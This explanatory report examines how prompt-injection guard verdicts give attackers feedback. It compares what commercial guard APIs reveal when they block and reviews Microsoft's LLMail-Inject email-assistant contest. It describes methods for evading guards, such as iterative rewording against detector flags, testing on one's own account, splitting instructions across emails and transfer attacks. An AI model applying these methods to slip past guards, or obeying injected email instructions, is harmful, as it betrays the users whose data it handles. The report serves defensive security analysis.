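# Guard verdicts as feedback for prompt injection attackers

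## How a guard's verdict guides an attacker's search

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text that a large language model treats as instructions, so that the software built around the model does what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked for. Many operators defend against this with a guard, a separate classifier that screens the model's input, its output, or both. The guard's verdict is its decision to flag or pass a piece of text. An attacker who can see verdicts learns from every attempt, including the failed ones, because each shows whether the guard catches a particular wording. How useful this is depends on exactly what the attacker sees and how many attempts they can make.

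For example, an email assistant that runs on a language model might read its user's inbox, summarise messages on request, send replies, and forward attachments. An outsider sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward a confidential report to an outside address. A guard screens each incoming message and keeps the model from reading any that it flags.

The outsider has a chance because of how language models take their input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that developers join their instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, and that the model has no built-in way to tell them apart. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. SQL injection exploits a similar confusion of commands and data in databases, and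 developers learned to prevent this with queries that fix in advance which part is data. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models, and advises designers to limit the likelihood and the damage of an attack. The email case is an *indirect* injection, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system but writes something that it later processes. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system.

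Guards appeal to operators because they require no change to the main model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a stand-alone detector sits before or after the main model. When the detector labels something unsafe, the system suppresses the output and returns a stock refusal. Three of the four detectors tested in the paper were versions of BERT, an older type of language model, that their developers had trained further on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies of prompt security collected up to May 2026, uses the looser term "guardrail" for policies and system messages as well as for filters and classifiers.

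### What comes back from a query

The sender of the malicious email does not have the guard's weights and so cannot compute how it will respond. Researchers call this a black-box setting. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge of the system. Such an attacker may still have query access, meaning they can submit inputs and receive the model's predictions as labels or confidence values. Nasr and colleagues count an attacker who receives scores as black-box, while Hong and colleagues use "gray-box" for anyone who gets limited internal signals such as log probabilities.

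Another common word is "oracle", which means any system that answers questions the attacker chooses. A guard is an oracle once the attacker can observe its verdicts. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, objected that the word doesn't specify what information the attacker receives. That detail matters most for guards.

Suppose the attacker tries two versions of the email and the guard blocks both. If the guard also returns scores, the attacker learns that the first version scored 0.92 and the second 0.88, on a scale where 1 means certainly malicious. The second version came closer to passing, so the attacker can continue from there. NIST describes how attackers use such scores to estimate a classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the score most, without access to the classifier's internals.

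NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for malicious email, exposed this kind of feedback by writing its scores into message headers. An attacker could collect the scores, use them to build a copy of the classifier, and study the copy to write emails that the real filter would rate favourably. NIST lists the case as a demonstration by researchers that led to no attacks in the wild. The filter stood at the same point in the mail's path as the guard in the example, although it had nothing to do with language models.

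Decision feedback gives the attacker less information than a score does, at most one bit per query. The attacker learns only whether the guard flagged the message, so scores of 0.92 and 0.88 produce the same verdict, and the verdict doesn't change until some version crosses the threshold and passes.

The third kind of information is where an attempt failed. Deployed assistants rarely depend on a guard alone. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a layered approach for its Gemini assistant, with security measures designed for successive stages. The email assistant might have a spam filter, the injection guard, a model trained to disregard instructions found in data, and a check on outgoing messages. An attacker who can't tell which of these stopped an attempt may spend a long time fixing the wrong problem. If the attacker knows that the guard stopped the email, they can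 make the wording less suspicious. If they know that the guard passed it and the model ignored the instruction, they can make the instruction more persuasive instead of disguising it further.

At the bottom is knowledge of final success only. The confidential report arrives at the outside address, or it doesn't.

### A lock with ten dials

A combination lock shows how much these differences matter. Suppose it has ten dials with four positions each, which makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A thief who can observe only whether the lock opens may have to try all of them. If the thief can feel a click when each dial is right, each dial takes at most four trials, and the whole lock takes at most 40. A two-stage lock falls between these extremes. The thief can tell when the first five dials are all correct before starting on the other five, so each stage has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

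| What the thief can observe | Most trials needed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the lock opens | 1,048,576 | about 524,000 |
| That the first five dials are right, then that the lock opens | 2,048 | about 1,025 |
| Whether each dial is right | 40 | 25 |

A display showing how many dials are correct, but not which ones, would help the thief about as much as the clicks, because the thief could test each dial by turning it and watching the count. The count corresponds to score feedback. The two-stage lock corresponds to the case where an attacker can see the guard's verdict separately from the final result.

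Measuring the same comparison in bits shows why a yes-or-no answer is sometimes nearly worthless. Identifying one combination among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely beforehand. When the thief tries a random combination on the whole lock, "no" is almost certain, and the answer carries on average about one fifty-thousandth of a bit. When the thief tests a single dial, the chance of "yes" is one in four, and the answer carries on average about 0.8 bits. Similarly, an attacker learns most from a guard's verdict on a text that could go either way, and very little from its verdict on an email that was bound to be flagged.

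The guard can take the place of the first stage. If one wording in 100 passes the guard, and one in ten of those makes the assistant's model obey, an attacker who sees only the final result succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who also sees the verdict needs about 100 attempts to find a wording that passes. Keeping whatever got it through and varying the rest, the attacker then needs about ten more to make the model obey, for a total of roughly 110.

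This arithmetic assumes that the varied messages keep passing the guard, but real messages don't always. Nasr and colleagues point out that the space of possible prompts is vast and discrete, and that small changes of wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. A phrase that gets an email past the guard may also make the email less effective at controlling the assistant, whereas the dials in the lock example turn independently. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

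Attacks on image classifiers gave the first good evidence that single-bit answers can be enough against complex models, though NIST traces early evasion attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. In 2017 Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which they presented as the first effective attack on deep networks and natural images to use only the classifier's final decision. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, often random noise, and moves it in small random steps towards the picture that the attacker wants misclassified, keeping a step only if the classifier is still wrong. The final alterations were about as small as those from methods with full access to the model, and the attack also worked on two of the company Clarifai's commercial systems. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti,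 Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report that the original attack needed over 100,000 queries and that later methods cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Their paper focuses on why flagged queries are worse for an attacker than other queries. These counts do not carry over to emails, because words cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can.

### Trying again without learning anything

An attacker who gets no useful feedback can still repeat. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

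1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5% after a hundred attempts, 63% after a thousand and 95% after 3,000. Defences that together stop 999 malicious emails out of 1,000 are therefore more likely than not to fail at least once against a sender who can send a thousand different messages. If the guard and the assistant respond to identical text in the same way each time, sending one email a thousand times amounts to a single attempt.

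For this reason, published success rates need careful reading. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), *attack success rate* usually means the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attempt achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. In the paper's example, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt reaches a rate of about 60% after 90 attempts, even though the attack itself has not improved. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of a guard unless the number of attempts is also reported. The paper also warns that this calculation may not hold for attacks that adapt or for sets of requests that vary in difficulty.

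A success rate averaged over many users is a weak basis for predicting what a thousand emails would do to one of them, because some inboxes are harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding against half of all inboxes and no chance against the rest. The average chance per attempt is 0.5%, for which the formula gives a success rate of over 99% after 1,000 attempts, but the attacker would succeed against only about 50% of inboxes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined this effect in data on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). For each problem or prompt, success approached certainty exponentially with more attempts, as the formula implies. The average over many of them usually followed a slower curve, a power law, because some had very low chances of success on a single try.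 One model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, lacked that tail of very hard items and did not show the slower curve.

An attacker who learns from failures makes better attempts as the series goes on, so *p* no longer stays fixed. *CoER* (2026), a paper on defending against adaptive indirect injection, measured how much this helps. Its attacker, a trained model, had at most three injections per task against Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. With full access to its earlier attempts and the target's behaviour, the attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases. Without either, it succeeded in 29.57%, or 109 fewer cases under the same injection limit. Hiding only its earlier attempts lowered the success rate by 2.95 percentage points, and hiding only the target's latest behaviour lowered it by 1.94. Giving the attacker the history of unrelated tasks lowered it by 2.78 points, about as much as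 hiding its own earlier attempts.

The gain is modest, and it doesn't carry over directly to guards because the attacker saw what the target did, which is much more informative than a flag. But three attempts also leave little room for learning, and the lock suggests that feedback helps more in longer searches. The comparison also rests on a single random seed. Still, it shows that even a very short indirect attack benefits from seeing consequences. With no feedback, the attacker still succeeded in nearly 30% of the cases, using up to three injections in each, so a defender who hides everything still has to deal with blind attacks.

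Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against the four detectors, giving the attacker both the detection flag and the confidence score. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. These results are reason for concern even for an operator whose guard reveals only that it blocked something, but they don't show how many more queries the same search would need without the scores.

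### Who sees the verdict

A person attacking a chatbot sees the guard's verdict directly, as a refusal or an answer in the same window as the request, and can try again within seconds.

With the email assistant, the notice appears on the recipient's screen, and the sender of the malicious message doesn't see it. Google's help page for Gemini in Workspace says that when the system finds malicious content, it warns the user and may answer from only part of the user's material or from none of it. A second Google support page gives the wording. If every email or document behind a request is suspicious, the user reads that a security risk "was identified and blocked". If only some are, the user reads that some content "was excluded for security reasons".

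One way for an indirect attacker to see the guard's notices is to open an account with the same provider, send the test messages there, and play the part of the user. During the test, the attacker becomes a direct one and sees every notice. Once a version gets past the guard, the attacker sends it to the real target. Hiding notices only from victims would not prevent this, because the attacker is also a customer.

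The more closely an attacker's test account resembles the victim's, the better a test predicts whether the attack will work. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Context* that an injection's success depends on the user's task and the system's policies as well as on the injected words. A company may label mail from colleagues as trusted and mail from outside as untrusted, and a private test account would not reproduce those labels. The attacker also doesn't know what the victim will ask the assistant to do. If the assistant is an internal tool, an outsider may be unable to get an account at all. The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds or borrows a substitute system, develops the message there, and hopes it works on the original. The copy-cat model of Proofpoint's filter was one such substitute.

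The attacker's other option is to wait for the injected instruction to take effect. If it makes the assistant email the attacker or open a web address the attacker controls, the resulting email or web request proves that the message passed every layer. This feedback confirms only final success, and its absence is hard to interpret. The guard may have flagged the message, the model may have ignored the instruction, or the user may never have asked the assistant about the message. *Beyond Instruction Override (2026)* notes that an attacker who plants content cannot control whether or when an agent (a model that can take actions) reads it. Even in the simulated tasks of *CoER*, which exist to test injections, the target never reached the planted text in about 3% of cases. Chang and colleagues also describe instructions that take effect only when a condition is met, such as the user later asking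 the assistant to pay an invoice. The attacker may then get feedback days late or not at all.

An indirect attacker without a test account gets slow, ambiguous feedback, and every probe lands in a real inbox where somebody may notice it. David C thinks attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and advises operators to log failed calls to tools and other software because these could expose an attack early.

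### Guards against injection and guards against misuse

Much of the best evidence on verdicts as feedback comes from guards that detect jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, where users work against the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, where someone else turns the system against its user. Jailbreaks mostly aim at content that is harmful to the public, while injections aim at a particular person's data or accounts, for example by deleting files or sending unauthorised emails. An operator may run guards against both, but the two kinds of guard have to recognise different things.

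A misuse guard looks mainly for forbidden subject matter. Instructions for building a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, and an attacker who wants them can disguise the subject but can't avoid it. An injection guard has to judge whether the instructions in a piece of text are authorized. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking the reader to reply with the details of a share offering. The same words may be an ordinary request from a colleague or an attack from a stranger. The user's own request also matters. An instruction inside a document is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the assistant to carry out what the document says.

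A guard that sees only the message lacks the facts needed to decide such cases. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user, so a detector could not catch them without also flagging a lot of innocent text. For an email assistant, this would mean withholding ordinary business mail. An attacker can also split an instruction between two messages that are each harmless when read alone. Chang and colleagues warn that defences that inspect inputs separately may miss the combination, so the attack can succeed even when the guard judges each message correctly on its own.

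An attacker can search the same way against a misuse classifier or an injection guard. If the guard has a threshold and a visible verdict, the attacker can test wordings and keep those that pass. The numbers measured on misuse classifiers are harder to apply to injection guards, and it is unclear whether they would be too high or too low. Injections may be easier to get past a guard because they need no forbidden subject. But they may be harder to develop, because the attacker often can't see the verdict and must also get the assistant to abandon what its user wanted. When the UK AI Security Institute searched with one bit of feedback per query against misuse classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, it could submit a request and observe the verdict each time. An attacker who emails injections to a stranger can do this only while testing on their own account, so the number of queries in such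 a search doesn't estimate how many emails a victim would have to receive.

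## What commercial guards reveal when they block

An attacker who tests a guard on their own account learns whatever the vendor chooses to report. The large vendors describe these reports in their developer documentation. Some guards return a plain yes or no, and others a score between 0 and 1. The most detailed verdict on prompt injection comes from an interface that Amazon introduced only in June 2026.

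### Guards built into the model call

Anthropic attaches safety classifiers to several of its Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, describes what a caller receives when a classifier declines a request. The response has the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, and a field called `stop_reason` with the value "refusal". Another field gives one of five policy areas: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else in the usage policy. A further field contains a short explanation for human readers. If the refusal fits no named category, the policy area and explanation fields are both empty.

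The caller gets no score but learns more than whether the request was blocked. The category helps them work out which part of a long request caused the trouble, although none of the five categories is prompt injection. The stop reason also shows that a classifier acted, not that the model declined in its own words. A refusal can arrive partway through an answer, so the caller may see how far the model got before the classifier stopped it.

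OpenAI applies extra checks to models that it rates High or Critical for cyber capability, such as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* (25 November 2026) gives the resulting error code as `cyber_policy`, which can mean two things. For organisations with Zero Data Retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI doesn't keep, the code may mean that a classifier flagged that particular request. An attacker can use this as decision feedback. For other organisations, OpenAI looks for suspicious activity across their traffic and returns the code once it has temporarily revoked access. An attacker who gets the error for this reason doesn't know which earlier requests contributed to it, and rewording the latest one won't help.

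### Guards sold as separate services

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell guards that check for prompt injection. Developers can run these guards on any text, even if no language model will read it.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns the least information. The developer submits a user's prompt and a list of documents, and the service returns "true" or "false" for the prompt and for each document, according to Microsoft's documentation of 3 May 2026. The developer of the email assistant could submit each incoming message as a document and learn which ones to withhold.

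Microsoft's filters return more detail about harmful content than about prompt injections. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for hosting OpenAI's models, they rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. For direct and indirect prompt attacks, Microsoft (5 March 2026) lists only whether the filter detected an attack and whether it blocked it. An attacker refining an injection would therefore see no change until it passed, whereas someone refining a violent request could see its severity fall from high to medium.

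Google's Model Armor, the proprietary detector among the four that Nasr and colleagues attacked, reports an overall result and one for each filter. A single filter covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks, so the caller can't tell which it detected. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* (26 October 2026) includes a confidence level for this filter. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* (19 May 2026) has only the match, so callers may not always get a level.

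The level would help an attacker more if the developer set a lower threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* (26 October 2026) lists the levels as low, medium and high, and the developer chooses the lowest one that counts as a match. If the developer flags everything from low upwards, an attacker who sees a blocked message drop from high to medium knows they are getting closer to passing the guard. If the developer flags only high-confidence cases, every blocked message has the same level, so the level adds no information beyond the block itself. Google advises developers to start at medium or high for prompt injection, to keep false positives down. At those settings, a blocked message can have at most two possible levels, which is much coarser feedback than a decimal score.

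Amazon offers two interfaces to its Bedrock Guardrails. The older one, ApplyGuardrail, treats "prompt attack" as a content filter, alongside insults, hate, sexual content, violence and misconduct. AWS's *apply-guardrail* (5 July 2026) lists four confidence levels for these filters, from none to high. By default the response includes only what the guard detected, but a developer can ask for the full output "for enhanced debugging", which also includes filters that detected nothing.

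The newer interface provides score feedback in the full sense. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), dated 16 June, introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, which checks separately for prompt injection, jailbreaks and prompt leakage (attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions). AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry* (1 August 2026) specifies a severity score from 0.0 to 1.0 for each of the three.

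The new interface never blocks anything itself. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* (6 August 2026), the developer sets a threshold and decides whether to block the text, retry, or send the case to a person. Because the threshold is part of the developer's own application, someone calling the interface from another account would see the scores but not the threshold that a particular email assistant uses.

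OpenAI's free moderation endpoint gives equally detailed feedback, but on harmful content rather than prompt injection. According to OpenAI's documentation of 24 November 2026, it returns an overall flag, plus a true-or-false value and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, which cover types of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A polite email asking an assistant to forward a confidential report contains none of these, so its scores would probably be low and would be little help in predicting whether an injection guard would catch it.

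The table compares the seven interfaces. Vendors often revise their documentation, usually without dating it, so the last column gives the date of the version described.

| Guard | Target | What the caller receives | Separate from the model? | Version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: classifiers on Claude models | Misuse | Refusal, with a category where one applies | No | 24 Nov 2026 |
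| OpenAI: cybersecurity checks | Misuse | One error code, for a request or for suspended access | No | 25 Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft: Prompt Shields | Injection and jailbreaks | One bit for the prompt and one per document | Yes | 3 May 2026 |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor | Injection, jailbreaks and misuse | Match per filter; confidence level where supplied | Yes | 26 Oct 2026 |
| AWS: ApplyGuardrail | Injection, jailbreaks and misuse | Category and one of four confidence levels | Yes | 5 Jul 2026 |
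| AWS: InvokeGuardrailChecks | Injection, jailbreaks and misuse | Severity score from 0 to 1 per attack type | Yes | 1 Aug 2026 |
| OpenAI: moderation endpoint | Misuse | Flag, categories and confidence scores from 0 to 1 | Yes | 24 Nov 2026 |

### Why vendors report verdicts

Developers need to know when a guard blocks a request so that they can program their application to respond correctly. Anthropic's refusals are easy to miss because they carry the status code for success, so monitoring software that counts errors doesn't register them. Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal as a separate event. When a developer submits requests in bulk, a refused request is also marked "succeeded", and the developer has to check the stop reason to find it. If a refusal interrupts an answer, the application should discard the partial answer, but an application that missed the refusal might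 show it to the user or act on it.

Developers also need to know whether to retry a failed request. A request to an overloaded server may succeed a minute later, but a refused request will usually be refused again by the same Claude model. Anthropic recommends trying a different model, and its API can do this automatically and name the model that answered in the response. If the request was refused for asking the model to write out its reasoning, Anthropic instead tells developers to change the prompt, and it lists common kinds of wording that cause the refusal. The list helps developers whose old prompt templates trigger the classifier by accident, but any caller can use it to learn what to reword, in at least this one category.

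Visible verdicts make false positives easier to find and correct. In 2025 a developer posted a question on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI API*, after a filter classed a harmless message as a jailbreak. A user had told a chatbot to switch a report back on and send it on the tenth of the month. The error gave a result for each category, so the developer could see that only the jailbreak filter had fired and that hate, self-harm and sexual content were all marked "safe". The error also included advice to modify the prompt and retry, which is what an attacker would do with the same information.

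OpenAI also warns that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page from 31 July 2026, asks customers who report repeated mistaken blocks to include the exact safety message, the time, the model and, if they have it, the request ID. Someone whose request failed without any message would have trouble making such a report, or even knowing there was something to report. Google advises developers to let users report wrongly blocked content and to use those reports when tuning the filters.

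Levels and scores serve a narrower purpose. They let a developer decide how cautious to be, which may vary within one application. AWS justifies its numeric scores by pointing to AI agents, which may take dozens of steps to complete one request, with different risks at each step. The email assistant's developer might accept a moderately suspicious message when the assistant is only summarising it, but insist on a much lower score before the assistant forwards an attachment. OpenAI warns that developers may need to recalibrate policies built on its moderation scores when it upgrades the underlying model.

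Finally, organisations want records of moderation decisions. OpenAI suggests using moderation results for logging, audit trails and human review, and Google mentions compliance reporting. Someone reviewing a decision months later will want to know which filter fired and with what confidence level.

These purposes don't all require the same detail at the same time. An application needs a distinct signal immediately to handle an error, but one bit is often enough. Tuning and auditing benefit from levels and scores, but these can be logged and read later. Model Armor's "inspect only" mode, which Google recommends for testing and monitoring, records violations in the customer's log and lets the request through, so the person making the request sees no sign of the verdict. Logging the details hides them from an application's users, but an attacker who is the vendor's customer can read their own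 logs.

### What the developer passes on

The vendor's response goes to whoever called the API, usually the developer's server, and the developer decides how much of it the end user sees. According to AWS's draft guide *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (13 January 2026), the response to a blocked request contains a stock message that the developer has configured and a separate assessment giving the filter and its confidence. The developer can show users the message and withhold the assessment. Google says that what the user reads after a block depends on how the application handles Model Armor's verdict, and gives "a generic error message" as the likely result of an attempted injection.

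The email assistant's developer could therefore see that a message scored 0.92 for prompt injection, while the user reads only that the assistant left something out.

Some companies pass on much more. Infor, which makes business software, lets its customers call language models through its own API with Amazon's guard switched on. The sample response in Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* (7 April 2026) gives the category of the violation and shows that the guard flagged the input, not the output. WSO2 makes gateway software that sits between applications and the services they call. Its documentation of 5 May 2026 describes a setting, "Show Guardrail Assessment", that affects how much of an Amazon verdict reaches the caller. In WSO2's example with the setting on, the caller receives the stated reason for the block and the policy behind it.

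OpenAI runs ChatGPT's guard and writes its notices. According to an earlier version of its help page, from 27 June 2026, users may read that a request "requires additional safety checks" or that "This content can't be shown". Some versions of ChatGPT still showed an older notice about multiple flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. The newer wording doesn't name the type of risk, so blocked users learn less from it.

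A ChatGPT answer may arrive at once, after a notice about extra checks, or not at all, so the user can see more than whether a request passed. An answer that follows a notice may have come closer to being blocked, which would make the notice a crude form of score feedback. OpenAI's developer documentation of 23 November 2026 describes a similar practice of delaying a streamed GPT-5 answer while OpenAI runs further checks on a user who may be breaking its policies. The ChatGPT notices are an unreliable guide to wording because they depend partly on recent account activity, so two people who send the same text might see different things.

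A developer who hides the category and score may still reveal the verdict. If an application answers every blocked request with the same stock sentence, and uses that sentence for nothing else, users soon learn to recognise it. Each query then gives them one bit, the same as seeing the "true" from Prompt Shields. To hide the verdict, the developer would have to make a block look like some other outcome.

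Developers can hide the details of a guard's verdict, but this protects less against misuse than against injection. Someone who wants help writing malware can open an API account with Anthropic or OpenAI and read the refusal category or error code directly. Someone who sends a malicious email is attacking someone else's application, and its developer can keep those details from them. But the sender may be able to buy access to the same guard, and the developer can't control what the vendor shows its other customers.

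## A public contest to inject an email assistant

LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which people tried to plant malicious instructions in the inbox of an email assistant. Microsoft ran it with researchers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and ETH Zurich, in two phases over five months from December 2024. The assistant and its user were simulated. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different prompts. After each attempt they learned how far their email had got, so the contest shows what people can do when they see an injection guard's verdicts.

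### The simulated inbox

For each attempt, a participant wrote the subject and body of one email. According to Microsoft's official rules, the goal was to make the assistant send an email that its user had not requested. To succeed, the message had to reach the model, get past the defences, and make the model call the software function that sends email. Participants didn't know the function's name, and the system removed the name from incoming messages in case somebody guessed it.

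The contest had four scenarios. In two of them, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the malicious one. In the other two, the user asked a question about some topic and a search component chose which emails the model would read, so an email that didn't match the question well enough never reached the model. One of the search scenarios also required the attacker to extract sensitive data from the inbox.

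Each scenario came with two language models and five defence configurations. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. One configuration used only Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Spotlighting flags nothing, so it isn't a guard. Three configurations each used one detector: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a language model acting as a judge, or TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activations for signs that it has drifted from the user's task. The last configuration combined all four defences.

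The contest had 40 levels, one for each combination of four scenarios, two models and five configurations, and teams could attack them in any order. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) explains that participants knew which defences they faced on every level, so they could adapt their emails to those defences.

### What participants saw after each attempt

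After every attempt, the contest returned true-or-false flags showing whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the email had gone undetected, and whether the model had generated a tool call. An attempt succeeded only if every flag was true.

Participants could therefore distinguish the three main ways of failing. If the email wasn't retrieved, they needed to make it more relevant to the user's question. If it was retrieved, either a guard detected it, or the model read it but didn't make a tool call.

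The flags contained no scores, and participants couldn't read what the assistant wrote. So when the model ignored an instruction, they couldn't tell whether it had overlooked the email, mentioned it in the summary, or warned the user about it.

Some levels gave more useful feedback than others. On the Spotlighting levels, for example, the flag for "undetected" was always true because there was no detector.

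| Defence | Email always retrieved? | Levels | Where the flags could show a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting only | Yes | 4 | Tool call |
| Spotlighting only | No | 4 | Retrieval, tool call |
| One detector, or all defences | Yes | 16 | Detection, tool call |
| One detector, or all defences | No | 16 | Retrieval, detection, tool call |

On the levels that combined all the defences, a single flag covered every detector, so participants didn't learn which detector had caught their email. But they could find out by sending the same text to the levels that used each detector alone, with the same scenario and model. The rules allowed each team one attempt per minute, so this check would take about three minutes. Participants made more than twice as many attempts as there were different prompts, so they may have often tried one text on several levels, but the totals alone can't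 confirm this.

Microsoft also fixed the models' random seed, so the same email sent to the same level should get the same result each time. If a flag changed after a rewording, the rewording was the likely cause. A commercial assistant may respond differently to identical emails, so an attacker might need to send each version several times to find out which is better.

### How far the teams got

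In the first phase, 621 participants in 224 teams made 370,724 attempts. That averages about 1,655 per team, or 41 per level if a team divided its attempts evenly. The two best teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two each solved 35.

These totals show that none of the defences held up on its own. Each configuration appeared on eight levels, and a team that solved 36 levels missed only four, so it solved at least four of the eight levels for every configuration, including the combined defences. By the same reasoning, each of the two best teams solved at least 16 of the 20 levels for each model, and at least six of the ten that required data extraction.

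Some levels were much harder than others. The contest was due to end on 20 January 2025, but in Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), the organisers reserved the right to extend it if at least 10% of the levels had been solved by fewer than four teams. The contest continued into February, so presumably at least four levels had been solved by fewer than four teams at the original deadline.

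For the second phase, which began on 13 March, Microsoft kept two of the scenarios and strengthened the defences. It added a blocklist to catch the emails that had succeeded in the first phase and paraphrases of them. It also added input sanitisation, upgraded Prompt Shields, gave the judge a new prompt, and moved TaskTracker to newer language models. It rewrote the assistant's own instructions and the user's request to discourage the model from obeying instructions in emails.

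The defender also gets feedback from an attacker's search, as the blocklist shows. Every attempt gave Microsoft a copy of the text and a record of whether it worked. Microsoft made these changes between the phases, but the operator of a live service can update a guard at any time, so what an attacker learned last week may no longer apply.

The remaining 90,916 attempts came from the second phase. Comparing success rates between the phases can't show which change helped most, because Microsoft made many changes at once. The participants and prizes also differed, and teams in the second phase could study what had worked before.

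### Why success per attempt is a poor measure

The contest's scoring affected which levels teams attacked and when they stopped. Points depended far more on how few teams solved a level than on who solved it first. The only team to solve a level received 34,000 points for it, and each further team that solved it reduced its value for everyone by 15%. Once ten teams had solved a level, the first had about 7,900 points for it and the tenth about 5,900.

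A team's first success on a level earned all the points available there, so it had no reason to attack that level again. Suppose a team first succeeds on its 500th attempt at one level and on its fifth attempt at another, moving on each time. Its success rates are 0.2% and 20%. The first defence looks strong and was much harder to beat, but the team got through both. For an operator, the number of attempts before the first success is more informative than the share of attempts that worked, provided the count includes teams that gave up.

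Teams also chose their own levels, which makes it harder to compare defences. The strongest teams had good reason to concentrate on the hardest levels, while beginners may have stayed with the easier ones. Attacks could then succeed more often against a strong defence that only experts tried to break than against a weaker one that everybody tried.

### How much the feedback helped

Every team in LLMail-Inject received the same flags, so the contest did not test the effect of feedback. The 36 solved levels are evidence of what skilled people can do with this feedback, but they don't show how many levels those people would have solved if they had seen only whether the whole attack worked.

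Persistence could explain some of the success. If each blind attempt had only an independent 0.1% chance of beating a level, a team would probably beat it within 1,655 tries. Solving 36 different levels this way would take far more attempts than the average team made, but the best teams may have made many more than average.

The amount of useful feedback varied between levels, as the table shows, but difficulty varied with it. The detection flag was informative only on levels with a detector, where an email could also fail by being detected. Comparing Spotlighting levels with the others would therefore mix the benefit of seeing a guard's verdict with the added difficulty of getting past one.

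An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning teams to see either every flag or only the final result on the same levels, then counting the attempts each team needed. *CoER* made a similar comparison, but its attacker had at most three injections per task. LLMail-Inject's teams had hundreds of times as many attempts to learn from, so feedback could have helped them much more, but nobody can use the contest to calculate the gain.

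The winners' accounts suggest that they used the flags. The grand prize winner, who competed alone as @0xSombra, built prompts up in small steps and tested them along the way instead of starting with long, complex ones. Tsun-Han Chiang, who came fourth, found that the judge caught a favourite technique and looked for other forms of text that it would miss. That search would have been hard without knowing that attacks were failing because they were detected.

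Other winners gave different reasons for their success. Abyss Watchers, a team from the security company Trend Micro, also solved 36 levels. They attributed their early lead to previous work on detecting prompt injections, and their later progress to strategies designed for each of the two models. All of these accounts come from winners, and teams that tested their emails just as patiently but solved few levels might have found the flags less useful.

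### The contest compared with a real inbox

The winner, @0xSombra, complained only that the assistant's output was hidden. "An attacker would test on their own accounts first", @0xSombra told Microsoft, and could read the assistant's replies there. Microsoft agreed that some real attackers could do this, but pointed out that participants had succeeded without it. In this respect, the contest was harder than attacking a product that anyone can sign up for.

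The contest also had rules that wouldn't bind a criminal. Each person could join only one team, and Microsoft threatened to disqualify anyone who used extra accounts to get around the limit of one attempt per minute. The rules prohibited automated systems as well, although participants could submit emails from a program through the contest's API. The results are therefore mainly evidence about human attackers, though an unknown number of them may have used scripts.

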